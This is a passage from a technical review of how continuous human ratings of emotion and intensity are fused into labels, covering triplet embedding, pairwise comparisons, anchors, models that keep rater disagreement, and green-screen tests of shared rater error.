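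If the two options are equally far from the reference, the probability is one half. It approaches 1 as j becomes much closer than the other option. A larger σ means more reliable workers. Mundnich and colleagues found that σ = 20 described the errors of the three busiest workers in each task well, with green intensity on a scale from 0 to 1. With this σ and a reference intensity of 0.5, a worker would be right about 83% of the time when choosing between 0.4 and 0.2, but only 54% of the time when choosing between 0.45 and 0.40.

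The algorithm looks for the positions that make the workers' actual answers most probable. It minimises the average over all answers of

log(1 + exp(−σw(dᵢₖ² − dᵢⱼ²)))

where w is +1 if the worker chose j and −1 if the worker chose k. This loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the answer given, so an answer that fits the positions costs little and a surprising one costs a lot.

### An embedding of four frames

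Suppose four frames, A, B, C and D, have true intensities of 0, 1, 3 and 7 in some unit. There are twelve possible triplet comparisons, three for each reference frame. If every answer is correct, they amount to this table:

| Reference | Nearest | Next | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C | D |
| B | A | C | D |
| C | B | A | D |
| D | C | B | A |

C is closer to B than to A, so B must be on the same side of A as C. B is also closer to A than C is, so B lies between A and C. The same reasoning puts D beyond C, which gives the order A, B, C, D.

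The answers also limit how the frames can be spaced. If A is at 0 and D is at 1, B must lie less than halfway from A to C, because it is closer to A than to C. C must lie below 0.5, because it is closer to A than to D. The true positions on this scale are 0.14 for B and 0.43 for C, but 0.05 and 0.20 would also satisfy all twelve answers. Adding frames gives more distances to compare, which narrows the range of positions that fit the answers.

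More frames also protect against mistaken answers. At the true positions with σ = 20, a worker asked whether C is closer to A or D would choose A with a probability of about 0.95. The loss is 0.06 for that answer and 2.91 for the wrong answer, D. But with only four frames, the algorithm could avoid the larger loss by moving C just above 0.5, and none of the other eleven answers would contradict that position. Among hundreds of frames, a mistaken answer usually conflicts with many correct ones.

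The answers cannot determine the direction of the line, however many there are, because reversing it leaves every distance unchanged, so someone has to say which end is the intense one. Like traces, the answers also cannot determine the unit. Doubling every distance and dividing σ by four gives the same probabilities. Mundnich and colleagues used the known colour signal to choose the scale and offset when they measured errors. A researcher labelling emotion would have no such signal.

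### How many questions are enough

With n frames, there are n choices of reference and (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 pairs to compare with it, so the number of possible triplets is

n(n − 1)(n − 2)/2

For 267 frames, there are 9,410,415 possible questions. Most are redundant. Mundnich and colleagues cite a theoretical result that the number of questions needed to place n frames on a line with bounded error grows only in proportion to n log n. The theory does not give the constant of proportionality, which depends on how accurate the answers are and how much error is acceptable. The team asked 0.5% of the possible questions, or 47,052 for the first video and 13,862 for the second. These numbers are about 31.5 and 15 times n log n, using natural logarithms.

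The difference matters for longer recordings. Doubling the first video to 534 frames would multiply the number of possible triplets by eight, but n log n by only 2.25. If the constant stayed the same, about 106,000 questions would be enough, whereas asking 0.5% of the possible questions would take about 379,000.

Measured against the true colours, 12.2% of the answers were wrong for the first video and 17.9% for the second. The method still recovered the overall shape of both signals, because mistakes on close comparisons fall in different directions. As with averaging, mistakes that most people share would remain.

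When the truth is unknown, Mundnich and colleagues suggest measuring disagreement by the share of answers that the finished embedding contradicts. That share was higher for the first video (16.1%) than for the second (12.9%), even though the answers for the second contained more mistakes. The share measures how well the answers fit together on a line, not how many are right.

### Keeping the shape of the traces

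The second method needs fewer questions because it takes the shape of the signal from the live ratings, which capture it well, and uses comparisons only to correct the levels. In the original version, Booth and colleagues fused the traces in the usual way and found the stretches where the result was nearly constant. They then had people compare those stretches and moved each one up or down to the value the comparisons gave it. Between two stretches, they blended the two corrections, so the label kept the fused trace's shape between levels.

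The newer version, by Booth and Narayanan, uses less of the raters' values. After aligning the traces and selecting raters who agree, it proceeds as follows:

1. Approximate each trace by straight segments, every second one of which is flat. The rest slope up or down.
2. Mark each moment of each trace as +1 if its segment rises, −1 if it falls and 0 if it is flat.
3. Take a majority vote among the raters at each moment.
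4. Cut out the stretches of the recording where the vote is 0.
5. Have a new group of people compare these excerpts.
6. Place the excerpts on a line by ordinal embedding.
7. Give each flat stretch its excerpt's value and join the stretches with straight lines.

Booth and Narayanan (2019), in *Trapezoidal segmented regression*, introduced the approximation used in the first step to separate intervals where raters' values deserve more confidence from those where they deserve less. The method is not fully automatic, because the researcher has to decide how many segments to allow. Too few would hide real changes, and too many would treat small hand movements as real changes and produce more excerpts to compare. Booth and Narayanan counted the peaks, valleys, plateaus and trends in each trace by eye, tried numbers of segments within 20% of that count, and chose one at which the approximation rose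 and fell with the original trace.

Here is a small example with three raters and ten seconds of video. The plus and minus signs stand for +1 and −1:

| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 0 | 0 | + | + | 0 | 0 | 0 | − | 0 | 0 |
| Rater 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | + | 0 | 0 | 0 | − | − | 0 |
| Rater 3 | 0 | + | + | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | − | 0 |
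| Vote | 0 | 0 | + | + | 0 | 0 | 0 | − | − | 0 |
| Label | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.30 |

The vote leaves three flat stretches, at seconds 1–2, 5–7 and 10. Suppose people find the first the least intense and the second the most, and the embedding puts the three at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3. Straight lines fill the gaps between them. The result is the same whether a rater's own trace rose to 0.5 or 0.9. An overshoot doesn't change it either, as long as the vote still marks the plateau after it as flat.

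The timing of the label still comes from the traces, so it keeps any lag that all the raters share, and an excerpt may include the start of the next event. The method also needs plateaus, and a mood that darkens steadily for five minutes has no flat stretch to compare.

### Turning pairwise answers into triplets

The people in step 5 can answer triplet questions, as in the original version, or say which of two excerpts has more of the quality. Booth and Narayanan prefer pairs when the quality is easy to order, because each answer then carries more information. But the embedding algorithm they use accepts only triplets, so they turn each pair into a triplet by adding a dummy excerpt r that is lower than every real one.

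If someone judges excerpt j to be less violent than excerpt k, then j must be closer to r than k is. This is a triplet with r as the reference, and nobody has to watch an extra clip to produce it. For the three stretches in the example, "first below third" becomes "r is closer to the first than to the third", and "third below second" becomes "r is closer to the third than to the second". Once the algorithm has placed everything on a line, the researcher reverses the line if r is at the top and then discards r.

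These triplets determine only how far each excerpt is from r. Placing an excerpt 0.3 below r fits them as well as placing it 0.3 above. Reversing the whole line is therefore not enough if excerpts end up on both sides of r. Using each excerpt's distance from r as its value would avoid the problem.

Pairwise comparisons also give little information about the spacing between excerpts. In the four-frame example, triplet answers showed that C lay in the lower half of the range, because people had compared distances. Pairwise answers would have given only the order A, B, C, D. If people agreed about every pair, the gaps between excerpts would depend entirely on the algorithm. Inconsistent answers help a little in estimating the gaps, because people confuse similar excerpts more often than different ones. A label built from pairs is therefore better suited to rank correlation than to CCC, which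 depends on the size of differences.

Ties are also a problem. *PREFAB* (2026), which uses preferences between segments to reduce the work of rating one's own emotions, notes that people often find two segments equal in emotion, and that a forced choice cannot represent this. A recording with many calm stretches will produce many such pairs.

### A simulated test of pairwise labelling

In *Crowdsourcing Subjective Annotations Using Pairwise Comparisons Reduces Bias and Error* (2023), Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues used a simulation to see when comparisons beat direct labels. Each of 512 imaginary items, such as internet comments, had a true toxicity level drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each of 100 simulated raters saw an item's level with some personal error and had a personal threshold for calling it toxic. One method took a majority vote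 of three raters on whether each item was toxic. The other had raters say which of two items was more toxic, or that they were equal.

To combine the comparisons, Narimanzadeh and colleagues used Elo ratings, a system familiar from chess. Every item starts at zero. If items A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected probability that A wins a comparison is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

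After the comparison, A's rating changes by k(S_A − E_A), where S_A is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. With k = 20, an item that beats another with the same rating gains 10 points. An item rated 400 points higher than its opponent gains about 2 points if it wins and loses about 18 if it loses. At the end, items rated above zero get the label "toxic".

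The main results depend on what the raters disagree about:

- **Thresholds.** The more raters differed in how much toxicity they required, the greater the advantage of comparisons. A strict rater and a lenient one can still agree about which comment is worse.
- **Perception.** When raters saw the items themselves differently, the two methods did equally well with the same number of tasks. Comparisons pulled ahead only with more tasks.
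- **Close pairs.** A moderate inability to tell items apart improved the results, because answers of "equal" drew similar items' ratings together. A severe inability made them worse.
- **Random answers.** Comparisons again matched voting with equal numbers of tasks and did better with more.

The team also gave half the items an irrelevant feature, such as the ethnicity suggested by a profile picture, that tended to shift raters' judgments in one direction. Both methods produced biased labels, though the bias was generally smaller with comparisons. The averaging argument would predict this, because comparing items removes a threshold that a rater applies to every item but not a prejudice that most raters share about certain items.

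The simulation supports using comparisons instead of yes-or-no votes, but it doesn't show that comparisons are better than continuous ratings. A vote records only which side of a rater's threshold an item falls on, while a rating also records how far away it is. A rater's threshold also works like a constant bias, which an additive correction could remove from ratings. The simulated raters kept the same threshold throughout, so the study doesn't test drift over time, which is the best reason to distrust traces.

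Narimanzadeh and colleagues also ran simulations with 2,048 to 32,768 items and found that the number of random comparisons needed for a given accuracy grew in proportion to N log N, where N is the number of items. They found the same pattern in real judgments of how much disagreement 41 Twitter conversations about climate change contained. Two people compared each of the 820 possible pairs. They measured accuracy against the Elo ratings from all 1,640 answers, so this second result shows how quickly the ratings settle but not whether they settle on the right values.

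### What comparisons gain and what they cost

Comparisons of separate frames or excerpts have no reaction lag, because people can take as long as they need to answer. They don't depend on how widely a rater moves the slider or on what the rater meant by an earlier rating of 0.6. They also preserve sudden changes, because there are no differently delayed traces to average and no hand movements to smooth the signal.

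Comparisons cost far more than live ratings. Mundnich and colleagues paid $0.02 per answer, so the 47,052 answers for the first video cost about $941, or $211 a minute. The second video cost about $277, or $93 a minute. For live ratings of film violence, Booth and Narayanan paid ten people $1 each per clip of roughly ten minutes, or about $1 a minute. Half as many colour comparisons gave almost as accurate a signal, but for the first video even half would have cost more than a hundred times as much per minute as the live ratings.

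Comparisons of emotion would probably cost more than comparisons of colour, because people need longer to judge them. Narimanzadeh and colleagues paid $0.20 per comparison of two conversations, estimating that each would take about a minute. At that rate, the questions for the first colour video would have cost $9,410. The length of a recording can raise the cost even more. A 90-minute film sampled once a second has 5,400 frames. With the constant from the first colour video, it would need about 1.46 million answers, or $29,000 at two cents each.

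Comparing only the flat stretches takes far fewer answers. Booth and Narayanan's five films produced 327 excerpts, which make 53,301 possible pairs. They collected answers in batches of 5,000 and stopped at 20,000, when another batch no longer changed the order of values much. That is less than half as many as Mundnich and colleagues used for four and a half minutes of green. Booth and Narayanan still consider the time and money a possible barrier for larger collections.

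The other loss is context. A single frame is enough to judge the colour of a green screen, but it doesn't show whether a person in tears has just lost a job or won a medal. Mundnich and colleagues acknowledge that single frames may be unsuitable for emotion. Excerpts help, but Yannakakis and colleagues describe a compromise in choosing their length. A short excerpt leaves out the events that give it meaning, while a long one may contain changes that a single rank cannot describe. Cutting where the raters saw no change deals with the second problem but not the first, since a quiet threat may still seem harmless to someone who hasn't watched the preceding scene.

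### Anchors and the missing unit

Comparisons place items relative to one another, so they cannot show whether a whole collection is intense or mild. In the simulated toxicity labels, Elo points only move between items, so the average rating is always zero and an item counts as toxic if it is worse than average. If all 512 comments were polite, the method would still label a good share of them toxic.

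Booth and Narayanan propose adding anchors, which are reference excerpts with known values. Suppose two anchors have agreed values of 20 and 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the embedding places them at 0.3 and 0.7. A clip at 0.4 is a quarter of the way from the first to the second, so its value would be 35. Using the same anchors for another set of films would put both sets on the same scale.

This calculation assumes that the embedding has the spacing right, which is doubtful for pairwise answers. If only the order is reliable, two anchors show only that the clip lies between 20 and 80. If raters judged a third anchor, at 50, to be more violent than the clip, the range would narrow to between 20 and 50. Closely spaced anchors could therefore provide a usable scale even where the embedding could not, but they would require more comparisons.

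Yannakakis and colleagues regard the need for reference points as a strength. They argue that raters always judge against some baseline, and that an explicit one is better than one that shifts without the rater noticing. But no instrument measures violence, so somebody has to decide that a certain clip has a violence of 50. A colour's value can come from the file, but a value for violence or sadness would have to come from a convention or from earlier ratings, whose values are unreliable according to the ordinal view. Researchers have used anchors successfully in questionnaires, but Booth and Narayanan leave testing them on continuous labels to future work.

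## Fourth view: disagreement should be kept

Averaging, distortion models and comparisons all assume that attentive raters of the same recording perceive much the same thing and differ mainly in how they report it. Researchers who take the fourth view think this is often false for constructs such as valence or engagement. If two careful people see different emotions in the same face, there is no single signal to recover, and fusing their ratings may produce one that matches neither person's perception.

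### A rise and a fall that cancel

Suppose a man slowly begins to smile while his manager criticises him. Three raters thought he was upset and now see relief. Three others thought he was at ease and now see him hiding that he is hurt. Their valence ratings might look like this:

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three raters who see relief | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
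| Three raters who see hurt | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The mean is flat, although all six raters saw a change. A majority vote on direction is tied throughout. A distortion model with negative filters could treat one group's traces as inverted copies of the other's, but the ratings don't show which group to invert.

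Keeping the standard deviation helps only partly. Suppose instead that the two groups had moved towards each other until second 2 and then gone back to where they started. The six values at each second, and therefore their mean and standard deviation, would be the same as in the table. Telling the two cases apart requires a record of who gave each value.

### Do people really see opposite things?

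The best recent evidence comes from still images. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) reanalysed ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters. In one model, people prefer the same end of each shared dimension and differ only in how much weight they give it. A more flexible model also allows people to prefer opposite ends.

The simpler model was generally enough for faces but not for artworks. Only 1.6% of the 2,501 people who rated the attractiveness of faces had weights that, overall, pointed away from the population's. The 553 people who rated artworks differed most in their preference for abstract or figurative art, and 28% of them were on the opposite side from the population. The simple model of one trace would need a negative scale gₐ for those people.

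The share also differed between groups of raters. By the stricter overall measure, 9.6% of the art raters had opposed weights, compared with 3.1% of 129 students in Japan and China who rated a subset of the same works. Higashi's data are single judgments, and the art ratings concern taste, where people can differ without misreading anything. These data therefore don't show how often raters see opposite changes in another person's emotions.

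*SeedBERT* (2022) suggests one way such differences arise. Raters agreed fairly well about which emotions a speaker expressed, but less about which was strongest. They often cited different parts of the same sentence as evidence. But for closely related emotions such as anger and disgust, they cited the same words and interpreted them differently.

### Predicting each rater separately

A model can learn to predict each person's ratings and leave any averaging until later. Hayat, Ventura and Lapedriza tested this in *Modeling Subjective Affect Annotations with Multi-Task Learning* (2022), using half-hour segments of seven Hollywood films. Seven viewers had continuously rated the valence of the emotions the films evoked, and their ratings had a mean correlation of only 0.29. The network had early layers common to all viewers, then branched into a separate block for each viewer and one for their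 average.

On average, this network predicted individual viewers' ratings 4.6 percentage points more accurately than separate networks did. The gain was 8.78 points when predicting the average rating, so keeping the separate ratings can also improve predictions of a fused target. But Hayat and colleagues reduced each rating to positive or negative, split at zero, so a viewer with a constant upward bias would seem to have more positive experiences. The network would then learn that bias as a difference in emotion.

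Models of individual raters also need enough data. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), models trained on about 140 examples per person reached correlations of 0.27 to 0.40 with individual ratings, well below their results for average ratings. The paper concludes that predicting individuals' ratings was not feasible with those data.

Higashi's model needed fewer ratings per person because it first learned from hundreds of other people. It then described each new person with four numbers, estimated from a few of that person's judgments. For artworks, predictions from a model without individual differences had a correlation of 0.43 with a new person's ratings, and using 100 of that person's other ratings raised this to 0.58.

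A rater's background seems to be a poor substitute for their ratings. Higashi found that the four numbers contained little information about age, sex or race. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026), a pilot with two AI models, found that a full description of the rater improved predictions of arousal, while demographic details alone made little difference or made the predictions worse.

*Learning Annotation Consensus for Continuous Emotion Recognition* takes a middle position. One network combines all the raters' traces into a learned consensus, and another learns to predict that consensus from speech. This raised CCC against the standard RECOLA labels from 0.391 to 0.437 for valence and from 0.651 to 0.666 for arousal. Both methods had the same target, so the comparison is fairer than many of those above. But the output is still one signal, so it could not represent both readings of the smile.

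### Predicting a distribution over time

Another option is to predict how ratings are distributed at each moment. *Beyond the Mean* rescales ratings to run from 0 to 1 and has a network predict their mean μ and standard deviation σ for each three-second window. It then converts these into the two parameters of a Beta distribution, a flexible curve on that range:

φ = μ(1 − μ)/σ² − 1, α = μφ, β = (1 − μ)φ

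At second 0 in the smile example, μ is 0.5 and σ is 0.2, so φ is 5.25 and α and β are both about 2.6. The resulting Beta curve has a single peak at 0.5, a value that no rater gave. With this mean, a Beta curve has two peaks only if σ is above 0.29, and those peaks are at the ends of the scale. *Beyond the Mean* acknowledges that the method cannot, in general, represent several groups of raters.

The spread of the ratings was harder to predict than the mean. For valence in RECOLA, predictions from sound reached a CCC of 0.54 for the mean and 0.25 for the standard deviation. For arousal in SEWA, one network using visual features reached 0.80 for the mean and 0.61 for the standard deviation. However, SEWA has only three raters. If ratings are normally distributed, a standard deviation calculated from three ratings is typically wrong by almost half its true value.

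*Dual-Constrained Dynamical Neural ODEs for Ambiguity-aware Continuous Emotion Prediction* (2024) uses learned differential equations to predict how a Beta distribution changes over time. It limits the parameters to keep the distribution valid. The example it gives also keeps the curve bell-shaped, which would prevent it from showing raters split into two groups. *The Ambiguous World of Emotion Representation* describes work by Dang and colleagues that uses Gaussian mixtures, which can have peaks at both 0.3 and 0.7. But a mixture of two Gaussians has five parameters, and six ratings at one moment are too few to estimate them well.

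These curves describe each moment separately, so they don't show whether the two groups' ratings crossed or met and turned back. Showing this requires a model with a distribution over whole traces (a stochastic process), which Atcheson and colleagues recommended for time-varying ratings.

Wu and colleagues modelled rates of change instead. One version used the distribution of individual raters' slopes, and the other used the slopes of the group's mean and standard deviation. For engagement with game clips, the CCC for the central value was 0.25 with the group version and 0.135 with the individual one. They conclude that raters are better represented as a group. But the slope of a mean equals the mean of the slopes, so the central value is nearly the same quantity in both versions. The difference in CCC may come from smoothing and is weak evidence about whether individual perceptions matter.

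A single measure of spread also mixes different kinds of disagreement. Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026) note in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* that a moderate average can come from people who all see a moderate emotion, or from some who see none and others who see a strong one. In ratings of 5,655 English texts, disagreement about whether an emotion was present ranged from 0.22 for anger to 0.46 for fear (1 is an even split). Disagreement about its strength, among people who saw it, varied much less between emotions.

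### Clustering raters before fusing

Clustering is a compromise between one label and one label per person. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, tested it on sentiment, emotion and hate speech in 40 text datasets:

1. For each pair of raters, calculate Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, on the texts both labelled. (For texts with several labels, a measure of overlap replaces it.)
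2. Subtract the result from 1 to get a distance.
3. Sort the raters into clusters, usually three, so that raters who agree are together.
4. Take a majority vote within each cluster.
5. Train a network to predict every cluster's label.

In 15 datasets, there were more raters than labels per text, so clustering differed from modelling each rater. Averaging the published scores over these gives 52.7 out of 100 for a network trained on majority labels, 57.2 for one that predicted each rater and 64.1 for one that predicted each cluster. (The score is macro-F1, which counts rare and common classes equally.)

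These averages overstate the benefit of clustering. The majority-label network scored 23.5 on Nigerian Pidgin and 26.5 on Mozambican Portuguese. A model that always gave the most common answer would score about 24 and 27, so those networks had probably learned nothing. These two datasets and Moroccan Arabic also account for over four-fifths of clusters' advantage over individual raters. Belay and colleagues scored every method against majority labels, so the test doesn't show whether clustering preserved minority perceptions.

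For traces, correlation could replace kappa. In the smile example, it is 1 within each group and −1 between them, so fusing within groups gives one rising label and one falling label. (Booth and Narayanan also clustered their film-violence raters but kept only one cluster.)

Most real cases will be less clear. In Higashi's artwork data, preferences varied continuously, with no gap between groups of raters. A clustering algorithm set to find three groups will still return three, and raters near a boundary may be more similar to those just across it than to the rest of their own group.

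### Different perception or error?

Keeping disagreement is only useful if some of it reflects perception. Checks of the rater should, in principle, give different results for different causes:

| Check | Careless rater | Consistently late rater | Rater with a different perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating the recording again | Second trace differs | Second trace is similar | Second trace is similar |
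| Rating a known signal | Follows it poorly | Follows it late | Follows it well |
| Giving reasons | Vague | Same as other raters' | Different but specific |

Repeat ratings can also show how much of the disagreement is stable. Suppose the variance of ratings consists of a part s² that all raters share, a personal but stable part p², and an error e² that changes each time. Then

correlation between two raters = s² / (s² + p² + e²)

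correlation of a rater with their own earlier ratings = (s² + p²) / (s² + p² + e²)

The stable personal share of the variance is the correlation between a rater's own repeated ratings minus the correlation between different raters. If raters correlate at 0.7 with themselves and at 0.4 with each other, 30% of the variance is personal and another 30% is error.

*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports the opposite pattern. Raters scored how subjective texts were, and on a subset of 250 texts their first scores correlated at only 0.089 to 0.237. When two of the raters scored these texts again, their new scores correlated with each other at 0.678, more than with either rater's own earlier scores. This suggests that much of the original disagreement did not come from stable differences in perception. But the texts seem to have been chosen partly because the first scores differed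 widely, so chance disagreements would shrink on a second attempt anyway.

Even a stable difference between raters may not be a difference in perception. If a person always responds four seconds late, the formula will count the delay as personal variance. Control tasks can help here. In *Knowing Your Annotator*, Barthet, Trivedi and colleagues (2023) had ten researchers and ten crowd workers track a changing brightness and a changing pitch, each for one minute, before rating engagement in 30 game videos. They called raters reliable if their traces moved in the same direction as the reference more often than not.

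Results on the control tasks correctly predicted reliability on the videos for 16 of the 20 people. Knowing only whether someone was a crowd worker or a researcher would have given the right prediction for 19, because all ten crowd workers failed both kinds of task and nine of the ten researchers passed on the videos. Three researchers failed the control tasks but still agreed with their group about engagement.

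More importantly, an engagement rating counted as reliable only if it agreed with the median of the rater's group. Someone who tracked brightness perfectly but found different moments engaging would count as unreliable. On the fourth view, that person's disagreement is the most likely to reflect a real difference in perception.

Rules based on agreement have the same weakness. *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) describes a large speech collection that excludes raters with persistently low agreement. The paper also stresses that disagreement can have causes other than error.

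Some projects that keep disagreement remove outliers first. In *Multimodal Temporal Modeling for Continuous Group Emotion Recognition in Multi-party Dialogues* (2026), the labels record the average share of each second for which five raters marked a state. For the "mixed" states of arousal and valence, however, the researchers removed any rater whose total marked time was at least 1.5 standard deviations from the mean. For arousal, this excluded one person in all 36 dialogues.

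With five careful raters whose totals vary normally, the rule would remove someone in roughly 40% to 70% of dialogues, depending on how the standard deviation is calculated. If it removes someone from every dialogue, that suggests at least one rater consistently understood "mixed" differently, and that disagreement may be worth keeping.

Missing ratings are also ambiguous. Ohman and Koufakou (2026), in *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation*, describe a rater who labelled only 184 of 1,677 passages from a novel. The researchers suspected that the rater was not very engaged, partly because the person had left similar gaps in other tasks and had not picked out the most emotional passages. A flat trace is ambiguous too, because the rater may have seen no change or may have stopped paying attention. Asking raters how confident they are could help, as *Emotion Ratings* (2021)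 found that stated confidence accounted for some of the inconsistency between people.

### The case for fusing anyway

Many uses need a single value. A film needs one violence rating, and a reward model gives a response one score even if people disagree about it. Ohman and Koufakou also found that models trained on single labels could score better on the usual F1 measure, although models trained on the shares of raters choosing each emotion better matched the spread of human judgments.

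It is also legitimate to measure how people see a recording on average, and that average can be reproducible even when individuals differ. *Visual Affect Analysis* reports that average ratings from two halves of the raters correlated at 0.87 to 0.99 for valence and specific emotions, although arousal reached only 0.69 in one set of images. But reproducibility doesn't show that the average describes any individual's view. If half of a large population saw relief in the smile and half saw hurt, every new sample would produce nearly the same flat mean.

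The mean can also misrepresent a clear majority. If five of seven raters see valence rise from 0.3 to 0.7 and two see it fall from 0.7 to 0.3, the mean rises by only 0.17. The median rises by 0.4, which matches the majority's ratings. In this case, the median is the better label for a study of majority perception.

The most serious objection is that differences in lag and scale can look like differences of opinion. Raters A, B and C in the earlier averaging example all perceived the same sudden change. The standard deviation of their ratings was 0.11 before the change, rose to 0.29 as they responded one after another, and then fell to 0.07. A distribution model trained on such traces would learn that people disagree after every sudden event, and could predict this apparent disagreement well from the sound alone.

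Wu and colleagues found a related problem with unbounded scales, on which raters' traces tend to drift apart over time. Predictions of whether the spread between traces would rise or fall were unusually accurate, mainly because the spread usually rose.

Correcting lag and scale first is therefore as important when the aim is to keep disagreement as when it is to remove it. The corrections have to be modest, because an unlimited time warp can erase real differences and a negative scale factor can turn a perceived fall into a rise. A fixed shift and a positive scale factor for each rater would preserve both interpretations of the smile.

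## Do errors cancel? Tests on signals with known values

The case for averaging depends on raters mostly making different mistakes, while part of the case for comparisons is that raters make the same ones, such as overshooting after a sudden change. We can't tell from ratings of emotion which view is right, because independent errors and shared errors can produce the same correlation between traces. Checking against an expert's trace doesn't resolve this, because the expert may make the same mistakes as the other raters.

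Independent errors are easy to tell from shared ones if the true value is recorded at every moment. Subtracting this known signal from each rater's trace leaves that rater's errors. The errors of different raters are unrelated if they err independently, but rise and fall together if they share a habit.

### Rating a green screen

Booth and colleagues designed a test of this kind, which they call "mechanically simple but perceptually demanding". Raters watched a plain green screen and moved a slider between 0 and 1 to match the colour's changing intensity. The Task A video lasted 267 seconds and had stretches of constant colour, fast changes and some very brief extremes. The Task B video lasted 178 seconds, and its colour changed smoothly with no constant stretches. Booth and colleagues reported ten raters in their original poster, but Mundnich and colleagues, who later used the same traces,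 report nine.

Mundnich and colleagues had people rate the colour of a green screen, which requires no interpretation, to study mistakes in rating separately from differences in what people think they are rating. Two people can disagree about whether a smile is happy, but a rater who puts the slider at 0.8 when the colour is 0.6 has made an error.

*Trapezoidal Segment Sequencing* (Booth and Narayanan, 2020) reports close agreement between raters, with an intraclass correlation of 0.97 for the average of their traces. This means that an estimated 97% of the average's variance comes from movements the raters share, and the rest from individual error. If their errors were independent, the shared movements would all come from the signal, and the average would correlate at about √0.97, or 0.985, with the true colour. After correction for lag, the actual correlation was 0.969 in Task B but only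 0.906 in Task A.

Squaring these correlations gives a rough breakdown of the average's variance. In Task A, about 97% of the variance was common to the raters, but only 82% of the total matched the true colour. The 15% difference came from errors the raters shared, and the remaining 3% came from individual errors. Recruiting more people could remove only the 3%. In Task B, shared and individual errors each made up about 3%.

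By the earlier averaging formula, the correlation ρ between raters' errors would be about 0.33 in Task A and 0.09 in Task B. However many raters were averaged, the result would then be no more accurate than the average of about three raters with independent errors in Task A, or eleven in Task B. These figures are approximate because Booth and Narayanan give one measure of agreement for the whole experiment. Still, independent errors alone can hardly explain why raters who agreed so well were so far from the true signal in Task A.

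### Which errors survive averaging

Some of the errors that Mundnich and colleagues list vary mostly from rater to rater. Raters differ in how quickly they respond and how widely they move the slider. Once the traces are aligned, differences of scale have little effect on the shape of the average.

Overshoot does not cancel when the ratings are combined. The signal triggers it, so the raters who move the slider too far do so at the same moment and in the same direction.

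The corrections that raters make while the colour is constant are a less obvious problem. When someone corrects an error that only they made, the correction comes at a different time from other people's and mostly disappears in the average. But raters who overshot the same jump will all drift back within the same few seconds. The average then shows the green fading when nothing on the screen is changing, and a model trained on that label would learn to predict the fading too.

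Raters also gave the same shade of green different values at different times. Booth and colleagues concluded in their poster that people could not both follow the trends and stay consistent with themselves over the whole video. Some of this drift must have been common to the raters, because averaging would have reduced drift that went in a different direction for each person, yet Mundnich and colleagues found that methods which fuse live traces could not correct stretches where the ratings were biased. One plausible cause is that all the raters saw the colours in the same order, which could have shifted their standards together. Showing the passages to different people in different orders would test this.

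A last shared error comes from perception. The monotonic distortions that Booth and Narayanan described in *Fifty shades of green* may be curved. If most people see a bigger difference between two dark greens than between two bright ones the same numerical distance apart, the average of their ratings will have the same curve.

The online comparisons that Mundnich and colleagues collected for the same videos suggest that people share some errors. In Task B, the true colours contradicted 17.9% of the workers' answers, but the average of the live slider ratings contradicted only 13.9%. A likely reason is that the workers and the slider raters misperceived the colours in a similar way. Comparisons of distance can therefore contain shared error too, because a worker can only choose the shade that looks closer.

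In Task A, the pattern was reversed, and the true colours contradicted fewer of the answers (12.2%) than the averaged label did (26.2%). The mistakes people made with the slider were much larger than any distortion of perception they shared.

### Averages, filters and comparisons on the same colours

Mundnich and colleagues compared three ways of producing a label. The first shifts each live trace by a lag estimated with Mariooryad and Busso's method, then averages the traces. The second is Gupta and colleagues' model, which treats each rater as a filter. The third discards the live traces and uses triplet comparisons to place still frames on a line. The table also includes two methods that keep the live traces but use comparisons to correct the levels of their flat stretches.

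| Method | Task A: r | Task A: mean squared error | Task B: r | Task B: mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift and average | 0.906 | 0.00489 | 0.969 | 0.00304 |
| Filter model | 0.903 | 0.00494 | 0.975 | 0.00241 |
| Triplets, half the answers | 0.973 | 0.00145 | 0.969 | 0.00305 |
| Triplets, all the answers | 0.975 | 0.00132 | 0.971 | 0.00285 |
| Average, then ordinal correction | 0.967 | – | 0.988 | – |
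| Vote on direction, then ordinal correction | 0.96 | – | 0.96 | – |

The first four rows come from Mundnich and colleagues, the fifth from the poster by Booth and colleagues, and the last from the 2020 slides by Booth and Narayanan. Booth and Narayanan round to two decimal places and give 0.90 and 0.96 for the plain average.

Mundnich and colleagues calculated the mean squared errors after giving each label y its best possible scale a and offset b for matching the true colour z:

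MSE = min over a and b of (1/n) Σ (a·y(t) − b − z(t))²

A label that was always half the true value plus 0.3 would have an error of zero, because the error is measured after the label's level and range are corrected using the true values. This is reasonable for triplets, which cannot determine a scale or an offset. But the live raters had a scale and were trying to match the actual intensity on it, and the figures don't show how far their average was from the right level or range.

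After this rescaling, the mean squared error equals the variance of the true colour multiplied by 1 − r², so the two measures are the same result in different units. The published figures imply a variance of about 0.027 for Task A and 0.050 for Task B. With these variances, the ordinal correction in the fifth row would have a mean squared error of about 0.0018 for Task A and 0.0012 for Task B.

Taking square roots gives the typical errors. In Task A, the typical error on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.070 for the averaged label and 0.036 for the triplet label. In Task B, it was 0.055 for the average, 0.053 for triplets and 0.049 for the filter model.

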